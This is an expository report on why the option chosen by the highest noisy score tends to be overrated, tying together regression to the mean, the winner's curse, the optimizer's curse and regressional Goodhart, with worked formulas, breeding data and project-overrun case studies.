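# Choosing by noisy scores: regressional Goodhart, the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

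## Why the option with the best score is usually overrated

Anyone who scores several options with some error and picks the one with the highest score should expect it to be worth less than its score, even if the scores are right on average. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean, auction economists call it the winner's curse, decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, and AI researchers call it regressional Goodhart. It affects, for example, oil companies when they bid for a tract and developers when they keep the highest-scoring of many answers from a language model.

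*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives a simple example. Three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst who doesn't know this scores each of them, and each score equals zero plus a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and +1, and each score is as likely to be too high as too low. The analyst then picks the option with the highest score. Over many repetitions, that score averages 0.85, although the chosen option is always worth zero.

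The units do not matter. If three projects are each worth $50 million and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $10 million, the project with the highest estimate will appear to be worth $58.5 million on average.

### The model and its vocabulary

The true value of an option, V, is what it is worth to the chooser. Smith and Winkler take this to be the figure an analysis would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The actual analysis might be a $50,000 consulting job, while the full one would cost millions. V differs from the eventual outcome, since a sound project can still fail through bad luck. Such luck evens out over many decisions, but the overestimate of the chosen option's value does not.

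The proxy score, U, is the estimate by which the chooser ranks the options. In the simplest model

U = V + error.

A score is unbiased if its errors average zero for each option taken by itself, whatever the option's true value. In symbols, E[U | V] = V, where U is the score and V is the true value. The left side is a conditional expectation, the average of U over only the cases where the true value is V. The equation means that if analysts scored the same option many times, their scores would average out to its true value.

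Expected disappointment is the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value. It is different from regret, which is the true value of the best available option minus that of the one chosen. In the example with three worthless options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 but the regret is zero, because no option was better than the one chosen.

### Why the average disappointment cannot be negative

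Call the option with the highest score w (for winner) and the option with the highest true value b (for best). They may or may not be the same. The winner's disappointment splits into two parts:

U(w) − V(w) = [U(w) − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(w)].

The last bracket is the regret, which is never negative because no option is worth more than the best one. The other bracket is at least U(b) − V(b), because the winner's score is at least as high as the best option's score. U(b) − V(b) is the error in the best option's score, which averages zero. Both brackets are therefore at least zero on average, and so is their sum.

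The argument depends on that last error, which has gone through no selection because the true values alone determine which option is b, whereas the errors help determine which option is w. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out the same argument as a chain of two inequalities, though he uses "regret" for what this report calls disappointment. The errors need not be normal or independent, and the options need not be equally hard to score. The disappointment disappears only if the truly best option gets the top score every time.

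Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and the same errors as before. The disappointment figures they published for this case in 2006 are wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, attribute the mistake to a simulation error and give new figures, but Ben-Haim's notes still reproduced the old ones twelve years later.

| Separation Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance that the best option wins |
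|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The two columns seem to differ because the first simulation compared the winner's score with the true value of the best option instead of the option chosen, which left out the regret from wrong picks. At a separation of 1, the winning score averages about 1.23 by direct calculation, which is 0.23 above the true value of the best option. That is very nearly the figure printed in 2006, and the other original figures fit the same pattern to within about 0.01. Wrong picks make up 27% of the total, and the regret from them, averaged over all picks, is a little over 0.3. Adding it gives the corrected 0.54. Disappointment still shrinks as the differences between options become clearer, but more slowly than in the original figures.

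### Why unbiased scores do not stay unbiased

Even if each option's score is right on average, the highest score can be too high on average. In a smaller example, adapted from one of Smith and Winkler's, two options are each worth 100, and each score is independently 90 or 110 with equal chance. Of the four equally likely results, three include at least one 110, so the winning score is 110 in those three and 90 in the fourth. The winning score therefore averages 105, which is 5 more than either option is worth.

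The loser's score averages 95. Over both options the errors still cancel, exactly as "unbiased" promises, but the choice has sorted them, with the lucky errors going to the winner and the unlucky ones to the loser. A chooser who acts on the winner and forgets the loser sees only one side of the account. (If the two errors always went the same way, because both scores rested on one shared assumption, there would be nothing to sort and the winning score would average 100. Smith and Winkler give the example of rival plans for one oil field that all use the same estimate of the oil in the ground.)

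An unbiased score is correct on average *given the true value*, but the chooser knows only the score and wants the average true value given that score, E[V | U]. With the three worthless options, a score of +2 and a score of −2 both belong to something worth zero, so E[V | U] is zero whatever the score is. The scores are unbiased but carry no information about which option to pick. In a passage that a reader quotes under Luke Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning" and say the decision maker should work with averages that take the scores as given. This requires some prior belief about how true values are spread, which is where the methods of correction start.

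In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest score is still the best bet. The problem comes when someone bases a budget or a promise on that score. If some scores are much noisier than others, the ranking itself can be wrong, because a high score from a careless study may deserve less trust than a slightly lower one from a careful study.

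### Galton's parents and children

The same pattern appears even when nobody is choosing. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, Francis Galton (1886) used family records to tabulate the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The average height in his population was 68¼ inches.

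In Galton's table, mid-parents of about 70.5 inches, some 2¼ inches above the average, had children with a median height of 69.5 inches, only 1¼ above the average. Mid-parents of about 64.5 inches had children who were taller than they were, with a median of 65.8 inches. Galton summarized the table by saying that children deviate from the average by two thirds as much as their mid-parents do.

In the terms used above, the parents' height is a score for the children's height. Its "error" is mainly whatever made the parents tall that their children do not share, and mistakes in measurement are only a small part of it. Selecting very tall couples also selects for a large error, and their children are shorter than they are by about that amount. Regression to the mean occurs whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated, whatever the reason.

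Galton's own table is the best evidence against his causal explanation of regression. He argued that a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, whose average is the average of the race, so they dilute the parents' peculiarities as water dilutes wine. People still tend to misread regression in a similar way, as a force that pulls the exceptional back towards the ordinary. But the table also shows regression from children to parents, and a child's height cannot have pulled down the height of its parents. Children of about 70.2 inches had mid-parents with a median height of 69.0. Galton noticed this and put the reverse fraction at one third, which means that a tall person's parents are on average much closer to ordinary height than that person is. Stephen Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, calls it a point "not about genetics but about statistics", and recalls that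 when he first met the backward version as a student, he assumed it was wrong.

(The two fractions differ for a dull reason. A mid-parent is an average of two people, so mid-parents vary less than individuals, with half the variance. The variation that parents and children share is the same whichever way one reads the table, and it makes up twice as large a fraction of the smaller total.)

Regression also does not make a population more alike over time. Galton checked this by adding two variances. After regression, the differences between families contribute 0.64 squared inches, and the scatter of children around the typical height for their family contributes 2.25. The total is 2.89, which is the variance of the original population. Each generation has as many very tall people as the last, but most of them do not come from the very tallest parents.

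The misreading does harm when someone selects extreme cases, intervenes and measures again. Senn simulates the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions with no treatment in between. The group as a whole does not change. But 285 of them have a first reading above the threshold for high blood pressure, and if a clinic calls back only those 285, their average falls by more than 2 mmHg, so they appear to have improved. The clinic never sees the people whose readings were normal the first time and high the second, and whose increases would have offset the fall.

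Martin Bland interprets a real trial in the same way. Symptom scores fell among 140 patients with eczema whether or not they received the active treatment, as one would expect of people who sought help when their symptoms were high. The falling scores alone cannot rule out a benefit from the dummy treatment. Senn suggests adding a third group that gets no treatment, because regression to the mean would improve all three groups equally. He notes that researchers have run very few such trials, and that these give reliable evidence of a placebo effect only for pain.

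### One effect under four names

The term "regression to the mean" derives from Galton, who called the mean "mediocrity". It is the broadest of the older terms and covers any group that someone selects for an extreme measurement, high or low, and then measures again.

The idea of the winner's curse came from the oil business. Thaler (1988) traces it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield who described it in 1971, and AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* also treats their paper as the founding one. When several companies estimate the value of the same tract, the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win. *On Competitive Bidding*, which goes on to model the idea formally, quotes the engineers as saying that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". The statistics are the same as in the example of the three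 worthless options, except that three companies score one object instead of one analyst scoring three equal ones. The practical problem is different because bidders can lower their bids and must allow for rivals doing the same.

Smith and Winkler coined "optimizer's curse" in 2006 for the case of a decision maker who ranks options by estimated value and has no rivals. Gelman, with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, independently reached much the same result in a 2007 paper. They studied a decision tree with many separate choices, each between two options. Picking the option with the higher estimate at every branch and then averaging those estimates overstates the value of the whole tree, so the error can build up even when each choice has only two candidates. Gelman says other researchers have cited the paper three times in nearly twenty years, which he attributes to its title.

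The newest name, regressional Goodhart, comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart for a 1975 remark about monetary policy, is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that the law covers at least four separate mechanisms. David Manheim then helped him turn the scheme into a paper, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2018). Regressional Goodhart is the mechanism that involves only noise. By Garrabrant's definition, choosing options by a proxy selects partly for the goal and partly for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The other three mechanisms need something more: a proxy pushed into a range where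 its old relation to the goal no longer holds (extremal), an intervention that breaks the link between them (causal), or another party with different aims (adversarial).

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) summarize this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* as "selection for an imperfect proxy necessarily also selects for noise". They use the same model as this report with different letters, where a metric M equals the goal G plus a normal error. They let the error have any mean μ, though their remark that the metric lacks bias makes sense only if μ is zero. They also select every option that scores above some threshold instead of only the top scorer. As with choosing the top scorer, the goal is predictably lower than the metric among options with a high M, but still higher than it would have been without selection.

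By this definition, the three older effects are all instances of regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the simplest Goodhart effect and add that "it cannot be avoided". The gap between metric and goal does remain as long as the metric is inexact, but a chooser who knows how noisy the scores are can avoid the disappointment by lowering the winner's score before relying on it. It is disputed whether so mild an effect should be named after Goodhart; a critic in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubted that the original law was about this kind of effect.

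## How to estimate the size of the overestimate

To lower the winner's score by the right amount, a chooser needs to know how many options there were, how widely their true values vary, how large the errors are, and whether the errors are related. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the correction can then be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic.

The number of options, n, should include every option that could have won, even those that someone scored and dropped early. The size of the errors is harder to find, because a single score does not show how wrong it is. One way is to have two teams score the same options without consulting each other. An option's true value cancels out of the difference between its two scores, so the differences contain only error, and their variance is twice the error variance of a single score. The spread of true values then follows by subtraction,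 because the variance of the scores has two parts:

Var(U) = Var(V) + Var(error).

Suppose the estimates for 100 projects have a standard deviation of $14.1 million, and the differences between the two teams' estimates also have a standard deviation of $14.1 million. The errors in each team's estimates then have a standard deviation of 14.1/√2, or $10 million. In squared millions, the variance of the estimates is 200 and the variance of the errors is 100, which leaves 100 for the true values. The reliability, which is the share of the variance in estimates that comes from true differences, is therefore 0.5.

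### From a score to an expected true value

Let the true values have mean μ, and let the errors average zero and be independent of the true values. Split an option's true value into a part that follows its score and a remainder:

V − μ = r(U − μ) + remainder.

The covariance of V and U is just Var(V), because the error has nothing to do with V. If r equals Var(V)/Var(U), the remainder therefore has no covariance with the score. When true values and errors are both normal, having no covariance means being independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score, and

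E[V | U] = μ + r(U − μ), where r = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error)).

This r is the reliability. If an option scores 10 points above the mean, its true value is, on average, 10r points above the mean. When true values and errors vary equally, r = 0.5. Neither is then likely to have contributed more to a score 3 points above the mean, so each contributed 1.5 points on average.

The formula applies to the winner as well as to an option picked at random. The chooser picks the winner by scores alone, and the remainder is unrelated to the scores, so the choice does not change its expected value. The expected disappointment is therefore (1 − r) times the winner's lead over the mean.

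Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same equation for AI systems. They explain that selection effort is divided between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances. They also prove that the equation holds approximately when true values are normally distributed and the errors stay within narrow bounds, whatever the distribution of the errors. In both cases the average true value keeps rising with the score, though with some other kinds of error it can level off or fall.

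### How high the top score climbs

To predict the disappointment before seeing any scores, one also needs to know how far above the mean the top score will probably lie. For n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected maximum is

m(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the share of the distribution below x. Any of the n draws can be the largest, and the other n − 1 must then all lie below it. This is a special case of the formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for the draw of any rank. (In Cook's formula rank 1 is the largest draw, although the accompanying text describes the draws as sorted in increasing order.) A computer has to evaluate the integral numerically for most n.

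| Options (n) | Expected maximum m(n) | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

The last column is an upper bound on the expected maximum and shows how slowly the maximum grows. The bound is about a fifth too high at n = 100 and gets closer only gradually. For ten billion draws, Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an expected maximum of only 6.45, against a bound of 6.79. Going from 100 options to 1,000 adds 0.73 standard deviations to the expected maximum, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.61.

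For n of 100 or more, a spreadsheet formula can replace the integral. Elfving's approximation, one of those Gwern compares, is the point below which a fraction (n − 0.393)/(n + 0.215) of the standard normal distribution lies. That point is 2.51 for n = 100, and the approximation stays within about 0.01 of the exact value up to n = 10,000. For any other normal distribution, the corresponding value is the mean plus m(n) times the standard deviation.

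If the options are all worth the same, every difference between scores is error, and the middle column is the expected disappointment in standard deviations of the error. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment*, compute this case for up to 15 options, and at 15 the expected disappointment is 1.74 standard deviations.

### The best of 100, worked through

Now let true values and errors both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. With 100 options, the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. The reliability is 0.5, so the winner has an average true value of about 1.77. The true values are also 100 draws with a standard deviation of 1, so the best of them averages 2.51.

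| Options | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.13 |

For the 100 projects above, with an average value of $50 million, the winning estimate would be about $85.5 million, the chosen project would be worth $67.7 million, and the best project on the list would be worth $75.1 million. Someone who budgets on the winning estimate will come up about $18 million short. The chosen project would still be worth nearly $18 million more than a random pick, though about $7 million less than the best one.

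Disappointment and regret both grow with n, but so does the value of the chosen option. Searching 1,000 options instead of 100 raises both the disappointment and the winner's value by about 0.52. The two increases are equal only because the reliability is 0.5. In this model, a longer list never makes the choice worse on average, though it does make the winning score overestimate the option's value by more.

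With σ_V for the standard deviation of the true values and σ_U for that of the scores, the general formulas are

- disappointment = m(n) × (1 − r) × σ_U
- regret = m(n) × (1 − √r) × σ_V

If the scores have reliability r, the winner's true value is on average r times as far above the mean as its score is, and √r times as far above the mean as the best option's true value is. Neither fraction depends on n, the number of options. At a reliability of 0.5, the fractions are 50% and 71%.

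Noise increases the disappointment much more than the regret. Suppose there are still 100 options whose true values have a standard deviation of 1, but the errors now have a standard deviation of 3, which lowers the reliability to 0.1. The top score then averages 7.93, and the option with that score is worth 0.79 on average. The disappointment quadruples to 7.14, while the regret rises from 0.73 to 1.71. The average regret can never exceed 2.51, because a random pick would do no worse than that. At a reliability of 0.9, the disappointment is 0.26 and the regret is 0.13.

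Regret also has a limit for errors of a given size. It is small when the options are nearly equal in value, because picking the wrong one loses little value, and when they are far apart, because the chooser seldom picks the wrong one. It is greatest in between, when the standard deviation of the true values is about 0.79 times that of the errors, where it reaches 0.30 × m(n) error standard deviations. For 100 options, that is about three quarters of an error standard deviation, while disappointment can reach 2.5 error standard deviations.

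The chance that the top scorer is truly the best option is a poor guide to either quantity. It depends on the correlation between score and true value, which is √r, or 0.71 in the worked example. With two options, the better one gets the higher score three times out of four. In Gwern's simulations, the chance drops to about a half with six options, and keeping it there with 100 options requires a correlation of 0.91 (a reliability of 0.83). As n grows, the chance falls towards zero for any correlation below 1, even though the winner's average true value keeps rising. Gwern points out that finding the top scorer to be second or tenth best is therefore no evidence that the score is useless.

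### When the options are far apart

The worked example draws the true values at random, but in a real decision they are fixed, and the expected disappointment depends on the gaps between them. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for three evenly spaced options, it falls slowly at first as the gaps widen, from 0.85 error standard deviations when the options are equal to 0.78 when neighbors are 0.4 error standard deviations apart. It falls to half its initial value when neighbors are about 1.3 error standard deviations apart.

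We can also check the formula against those figures. Three evenly spaced values have a sample standard deviation equal to the gap between them, so we can apply the formula to three random true values with that spread. For gaps of 1, 2 and 3 it predicts disappointments of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.27, while the corrected table has 0.54, 0.21 and 0.07. The formula is close when the options' scores overlap and far too high when they don't. Random draws sometimes put the top two options close together, even when the spread is wide on average, and most of the remaining disappointment comes from those near-ties, which can't occur with wide, even gaps.

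A chooser who knows only the overall spread should use the formula. But if the chooser has good reason, apart from the scores, to think that one option is better than the rest by several standard deviations of the error, they can expect much less disappointment than the formula predicts.

### Scores of unequal quality

So far every score has been equally noisy. If some options are harder to measure than others, their scores spread further in both directions, so they are overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of the list. The ones at the bottom go unnoticed because people choose from the top.

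Vilkkumaa and Liesiö construct an extreme case with 20 options in two groups of ten. True values average zero in both groups. In the first group, true values have a standard deviation of 4, and scores are 2 points too high on average, with an error standard deviation of 1. In the second, true values have a standard deviation of 1, and scores are only 0.1 too high on average, but with an error standard deviation of 10. Using the table of expected maxima, the highest score in the first group averages about 8.3, and the option behind it is worth about 6.0 on average. The highest score in the second group averages about 15.6, but its option is worth only about 0.15 on average. The highest score overall therefore usually comes from the second group, which is the worse one to pick from.

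Removing the bias makes the choice worse. Subtracting the 2 points from the accurate scores and the 0.1 from the noisy ones makes every score right on average, but it pushes the accurate group further down the ranking. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö find that the chosen option is then worth about 0.40 less than before.

The regression formula still works here if each option gets its own reliability. The accurate scores have a reliability of 16/17, or 0.94, and the noisy ones 1/101, or 0.01. The formula lowers high scores, but it can change the order of the options only when their reliabilities differ.

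### Errors that the options share

An error that raises every option's score equally cannot change which one wins, but it does increase the expected disappointment. In Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's example of ten worthless options, adding 0.5 to every score raises the expected disappointment from 1.54 to 2.04. Anyone who knows the size of such a bias can subtract it. It can't be estimated from the scores alone, because they would look the same if every option were really worth 0.5 more.

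Often the shared error is random, as when the valuation of every oil field uses the same forecast of the oil price. If the errors of any two options have a correlation of ρ, each error can be split into a common part with a share ρ of the variance and a separate part with the other 1 − ρ. Only the separate part affects the ranking, so the calculation should use (1 − ρ) times the full error variance. It should also use each score's difference from the batch average, because that average contains the same common error.

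If the errors in the scores of the same 100 options are as large as before but half of their variance is shared, the separate variance is 0.5 and the effective reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The winner's expected value rises from 1.77 to 2.05 and the expected disappointment falls from 1.77 to 1.02, even though the individual scores are no more accurate.

The common part of the error still makes a budget inaccurate. It averages zero over many separate decisions, but within one decision it shifts every estimate in the same direction, so picking ten projects instead of one doesn't reduce it. If the oil price forecast was too high, all ten projects will fall short of their estimates.

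### A check against breeding records

Breeders have used the same formula for generations and have compared it with what happened. They measure animals or plants, keep the best as parents and measure the offspring. The selection differential S is the amount by which the selected parents exceed the average of their population, and the response R is the amount by which their offspring exceed it. The breeder's equation is

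R = h²S,

where h² is the heritability, the share of the variance in the measured trait that comes from gene effects which parents pass on additively. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* derives it from a straight-line regression of offspring on the average of their parents, the same kind of line whose slope Galton put at two thirds for height.

In animal breeding, the score is the measured trait, and the true value is the "breeding value", the part of an animal's superiority that its offspring inherit on average. The error is everything else that made the parent exceptional, such as good feed or a lucky combination of genes that breaks up in the next generation. If a breeder keeps the top 5% of a normally distributed population, the parents average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. With a heritability of 0.3, their offspring should average 0.62 standard deviations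 above it. If the breeder keeps the top 25%, the parents average 1.27 above and the offspring should average 0.38.

Plant breeders can also raise the reliability by growing the same variety in many plots. The formula that Beavis, Lamkey and Mahama give in *Selection Response* divides the plot error variance by the total number of plots. Some varieties do better in particular places, and the variance from this falls only as the number of places rises. Suppose the genetic variance is 1, the variance from places is 1 and the plot error variance is 4. Four plots in a single field give a heritability of 0.33, and one plot in each of four fields gives 0.44. Adding plots in one field can't raise the heritability above 0.5. Two teams that value projects from the same market study are much like two plots in one field. Their estimates will agree too well, and a reliability calculated from that agreement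 will be too high.

The experimental record is mixed. In a 1988 review of experiments in all animal species, Sheridan compared heritabilities estimated from relatives with those implied by the actual response to selection, and found no strong agreement (cited in Thompson and Atkins, 1994, *Sources of information for estimating heritability from selection experiments*). James replied in 1990 that sampling error seemed to be a major cause of the discrepancy. That is plausible, since selection experiments are expensive and the herds are often small, but it also means that many of these experiments were too imprecise to test the equation closely.

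Thompson and Atkins reanalyzed one of the larger selection experiments. From 1956 to 1974, breeders of Scottish Blackface sheep kept one flock selected for long cannon bones (a bone in the lower leg, whose length they adjusted for body weight), one selected for short cannon bones and one bred at random, each with about 270 ewes. By the end, resemblance among relatives within each of the three flocks gave heritabilities between 0.64 and 0.70. The divergence between the long-boned and short-boned flocks gave a heritability of 0.57, so the response to selection was about 10 to 20 percent smaller than the estimates from relatives predicted. Thompson and Atkins describe the difference between the two kinds of estimate as approaching statistical significance.

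They also explain why the two need not match exactly. Selection and inbreeding reduce the genetic variance in a flock, so a heritability measured before selection overstates the gains still possible in later generations. The same thing happens when candidates are screened in stages. The shortlisted candidates differ less in true value than the original field did, so a second test of the same accuracy has lower reliability among them.

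Real responses can also depart from the straight line. The equation predicts equal progress from selecting for large or small animals, but *Linear heritability estimates* reports that the response is often greater in one direction, as with growth rate in mice. In fruit flies the slope also depends on sex, which a single pooled reliability would hide. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* cites estimates for the number of abdominal bristles in which the slope of sons on fathers is 0.13 and that of daughters on fathers is 0.40. By the chapter's calculation, if a breeder picked fathers with two more bristles than average and mothers with one fewer, the daughters would gain about half a bristle and the sons would lose a little.

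In plant breeding, Beavis and colleagues teach that realized gains are always smaller than predicted gains. One reason they give is that the usual estimates of heritable variance include gene interactions that offspring do not fully inherit. Schmidt, Hartung and colleagues (2019) add in *Heritability in Plant Breeding on a Genotype-Difference Basis* that modern trials often violate the assumptions behind the standard calculation, such as balanced data. Anyone who bases the reliability on optimistic assumptions will likewise overestimate the value of the option they choose. If the reliability in the example of 100 options were 0.4 instead of the assumed 0.5, a winning score of 3.55 would correspond to an expected true value of 1.42, not 1.77.

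## How to tell selection from biased forecasting when projects disappoint

Chosen projects tend to cost more and earn less than forecast. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite research in which companies had overstated the revenue of roughly 80% of their capital investments, and a figure from the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg that 90% of large transport projects run over budget, by 27.6% on average. The forecasters may have been too optimistic, or the promoters may have deliberately understated the costs to get approval. Both are systematic biases, which distort forecasts whether or not anyone acts on them. But selection alone can produce the same shortfall from forecasts that are right on average, because the projects chosen tend to be those whose revenue was overestimated or whose costs were underestimated.

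The selection explanation is older than the name "optimizer's curse". Smith and Winkler (2006) credit two earlier works with noticing the effect. One is a two-page note from 1974 by K. C. Brown on the "apparent bias" of revenue estimates for capital investments, and the other is a 1984 article by Harrison and March on "postdecision surprises", the differences between a chosen option's actual and estimated results. Quirk and Terasawa made a similar argument about cost underestimates in pioneer projects in 1986. Smith and Winkler also suggested that the effect may help explain why executives distrust formal analysis. An executive who keeps seeing results fall short of forecasts may blame the analysts, even if they have done nothing wrong.

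### The case for deception and the reply

From 2002 onwards, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that promoters' misrepresentation is the main cause of cost overruns, though his later papers put more weight on optimism. They reasoned that honest errors and optimism should shrink as forecasters learn, but cost forecasts had not improved over time. They also based an argument on the average error. If honest mistakes were the cause, Flyvbjerg wrote in 2009, "we would expect a less biased distribution of errors in forecasts around zero".

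In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) show that the second argument is invalid. Their model requires only that a more favorable forecast make approval more likely, so politics or chance can also influence the decision. Approved projects will still disappoint on average, even if the forecasts for all proposals are unbiased overall. The argument from learning has a similar weakness. Experience can remove a forecaster's average error, but the selection effect remains unless the forecasts also become more precise.

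Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors and picked the 100 proposals with the highest ratio of estimated benefits to estimated costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects' costs were underestimated and their benefits overestimated, each by about 15% on average. With a standard deviation of 50%, both averages were about 30%. A survey they cite of 21 studies found average cost overruns between 0% and 50%, so selection could account for overruns of the usual size. Whether it does depends on how large the errors in real forecasts are, which the simulation assumes rather than estimates.

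One objection to the selection explanation is that forecasts may have little influence on which projects get built. Eliasson and Fosgerau acknowledge that some studies found little or no effect of benefit-cost ratios on approval. They reply that cost alone nearly always matters, and that many weak ideas are dropped before anyone publishes an estimate. This is plausible but hard to check, because the dropped ideas leave no record. Eliasson and Fosgerau also accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. They reject Flyvbjerg's inference from the average error but do not claim that his conclusion is false.

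### Splitting the shortfall

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö wanted to measure how much each cause contributes. Their method starts by imagining that someone corrects every estimate so that it is right on average for an option of any given true value, and then chooses again. Let w be the original winner, and let w* be the winner by the corrected scores U*. In terms of disappointment,

- total bias = average of U(w) − V(w)
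- selection bias = average of U*(w*) − V(w*)
- systematic bias = total bias − selection bias.

(They subtract in the opposite order, so their biases are negative when options disappoint.)

In the earlier example of ten worthless options whose estimates are all 0.5 too high, selection accounts for 1.54 of the total disappointment of 2.04, or 75%. With a single option, selection accounts for none of the disappointment. The same bias can therefore account for all of the disappointment or a quarter of it, depending on how many options the forecasters scored.

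The definition can give odd results when some options are much harder to score than others. In the earlier example of 20 options in two groups, correcting the estimates increases disappointment by about 0.13, so by this definition systematic optimism was reducing disappointment.

### Why the chosen projects are not enough

Most organizations know the outcomes of only the projects they carried out, so they compare those outcomes with their forecasts and treat the average gap as bias. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tested this method on 100 simulated decisions with between 3 and 10 options each. True values averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates were 0.2 too high on average with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The chosen options fell short of their estimates by 45 units in total, of which 20 came from systematic bias and the rest from selection. A standard regression on the chosen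 options put the bias at 0.45 per estimate, enough to account for the whole shortfall.

The mistake can also lead to blaming the wrong people. In another simulation, six business units whose forecasts differed in bias and noise competed repeatedly for the same money. One unit's forecasts were unbiased, but judged by its winning projects alone, it appeared to have the third-largest bias of the six. This method exaggerates a unit's bias more when its forecasts are noisier, because a noisy unit wins mainly when its errors are favorable.

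The estimates of the rejected options make it possible to separate the two causes. In a simple case this takes only a regression and an average. If the estimates alone decided the choice, the average outcome at any given estimate is the same for chosen and rejected options. An analyst can therefore fit a line that predicts outcomes from estimates using only the chosen options, and then read off its value at the average estimate of *all* the options. This gives the average true value of all of them, and the gap between the two averages is the systematic bias. In the simulation above, the correct line is

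expected true value = 3 + 0.8 × (estimate − 3.2).

The average estimate over all options is 3.2, where the line gives 3, so the bias is 0.2. Without the rejected options' estimates, the analyst would not know where on the line to look. (Fitting the line the other way, to predict estimates from outcomes, does not work, because among the chosen options the estimates are too high at every outcome.)

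Vilkkumaa and Liesiö use a more general method called expectation maximization, which can handle cases where options or decisions differ in kind. It treats the outcomes of the rejected options as missing data and works in four steps:

1. Start with rough guesses for the average true value, the spread of true values, the bias and the size of the errors.
2. For every rejected option, use these guesses and its recorded estimate to calculate its expected true value and the remaining uncertainty about it.
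3. Recalculate the guesses from all the options, using known outcomes for the chosen ones and the results of step 2 for the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In the simulation of 100 decisions, this put the bias at 0.22 and its share of the shortfall at 49%, close to the true 44%.

### California's highway contracts

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö then applied the method to 5,610 highway jobs for which California's transport department, Caltrans, sought bids between 2000 and 2014. Each decision was a choice among contractors' bids for one job, with 1 to 33 bids per job and an average of 5.8. Caltrans normally takes the lowest bid, and did so for 86% of the jobs. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion, but Caltrans paid $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or 11%.

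| Source of the overrun | Billions of dollars | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | 0.67 | 24% | 0–45% |
| Selection | 1.85 | 67% | 49–82% |
| Unexplained | 0.25 | 9% | 3–20% |

Highway jobs differ in size and difficulty, so the model gives each job its own average cost and its own spread among contractors. As a result, the bids for a single job cannot show how much of their spread is error. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö therefore estimated the bias and the size of the errors from the 131 jobs with only one bid, where there was no selection among bids. They found that an unbiased estimate would be 2.7% higher than those bids. Applied to all the winning bids, 2.7% comes to $0.67 billion, the 24% in the table.

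The result therefore depends on 131 unusual jobs. A contractor with rivals has more reason to bid low and hope to recover the money through later contract changes, and the model would count any extra underbidding of this kind as selection. The model also assumes the same percentage bias for large and small jobs. The average job overran by 6%, compared with 11% for the total, so the larger jobs must have overrun by a higher percentage. A bias of 2.7% explains almost half of the average job's overrun.

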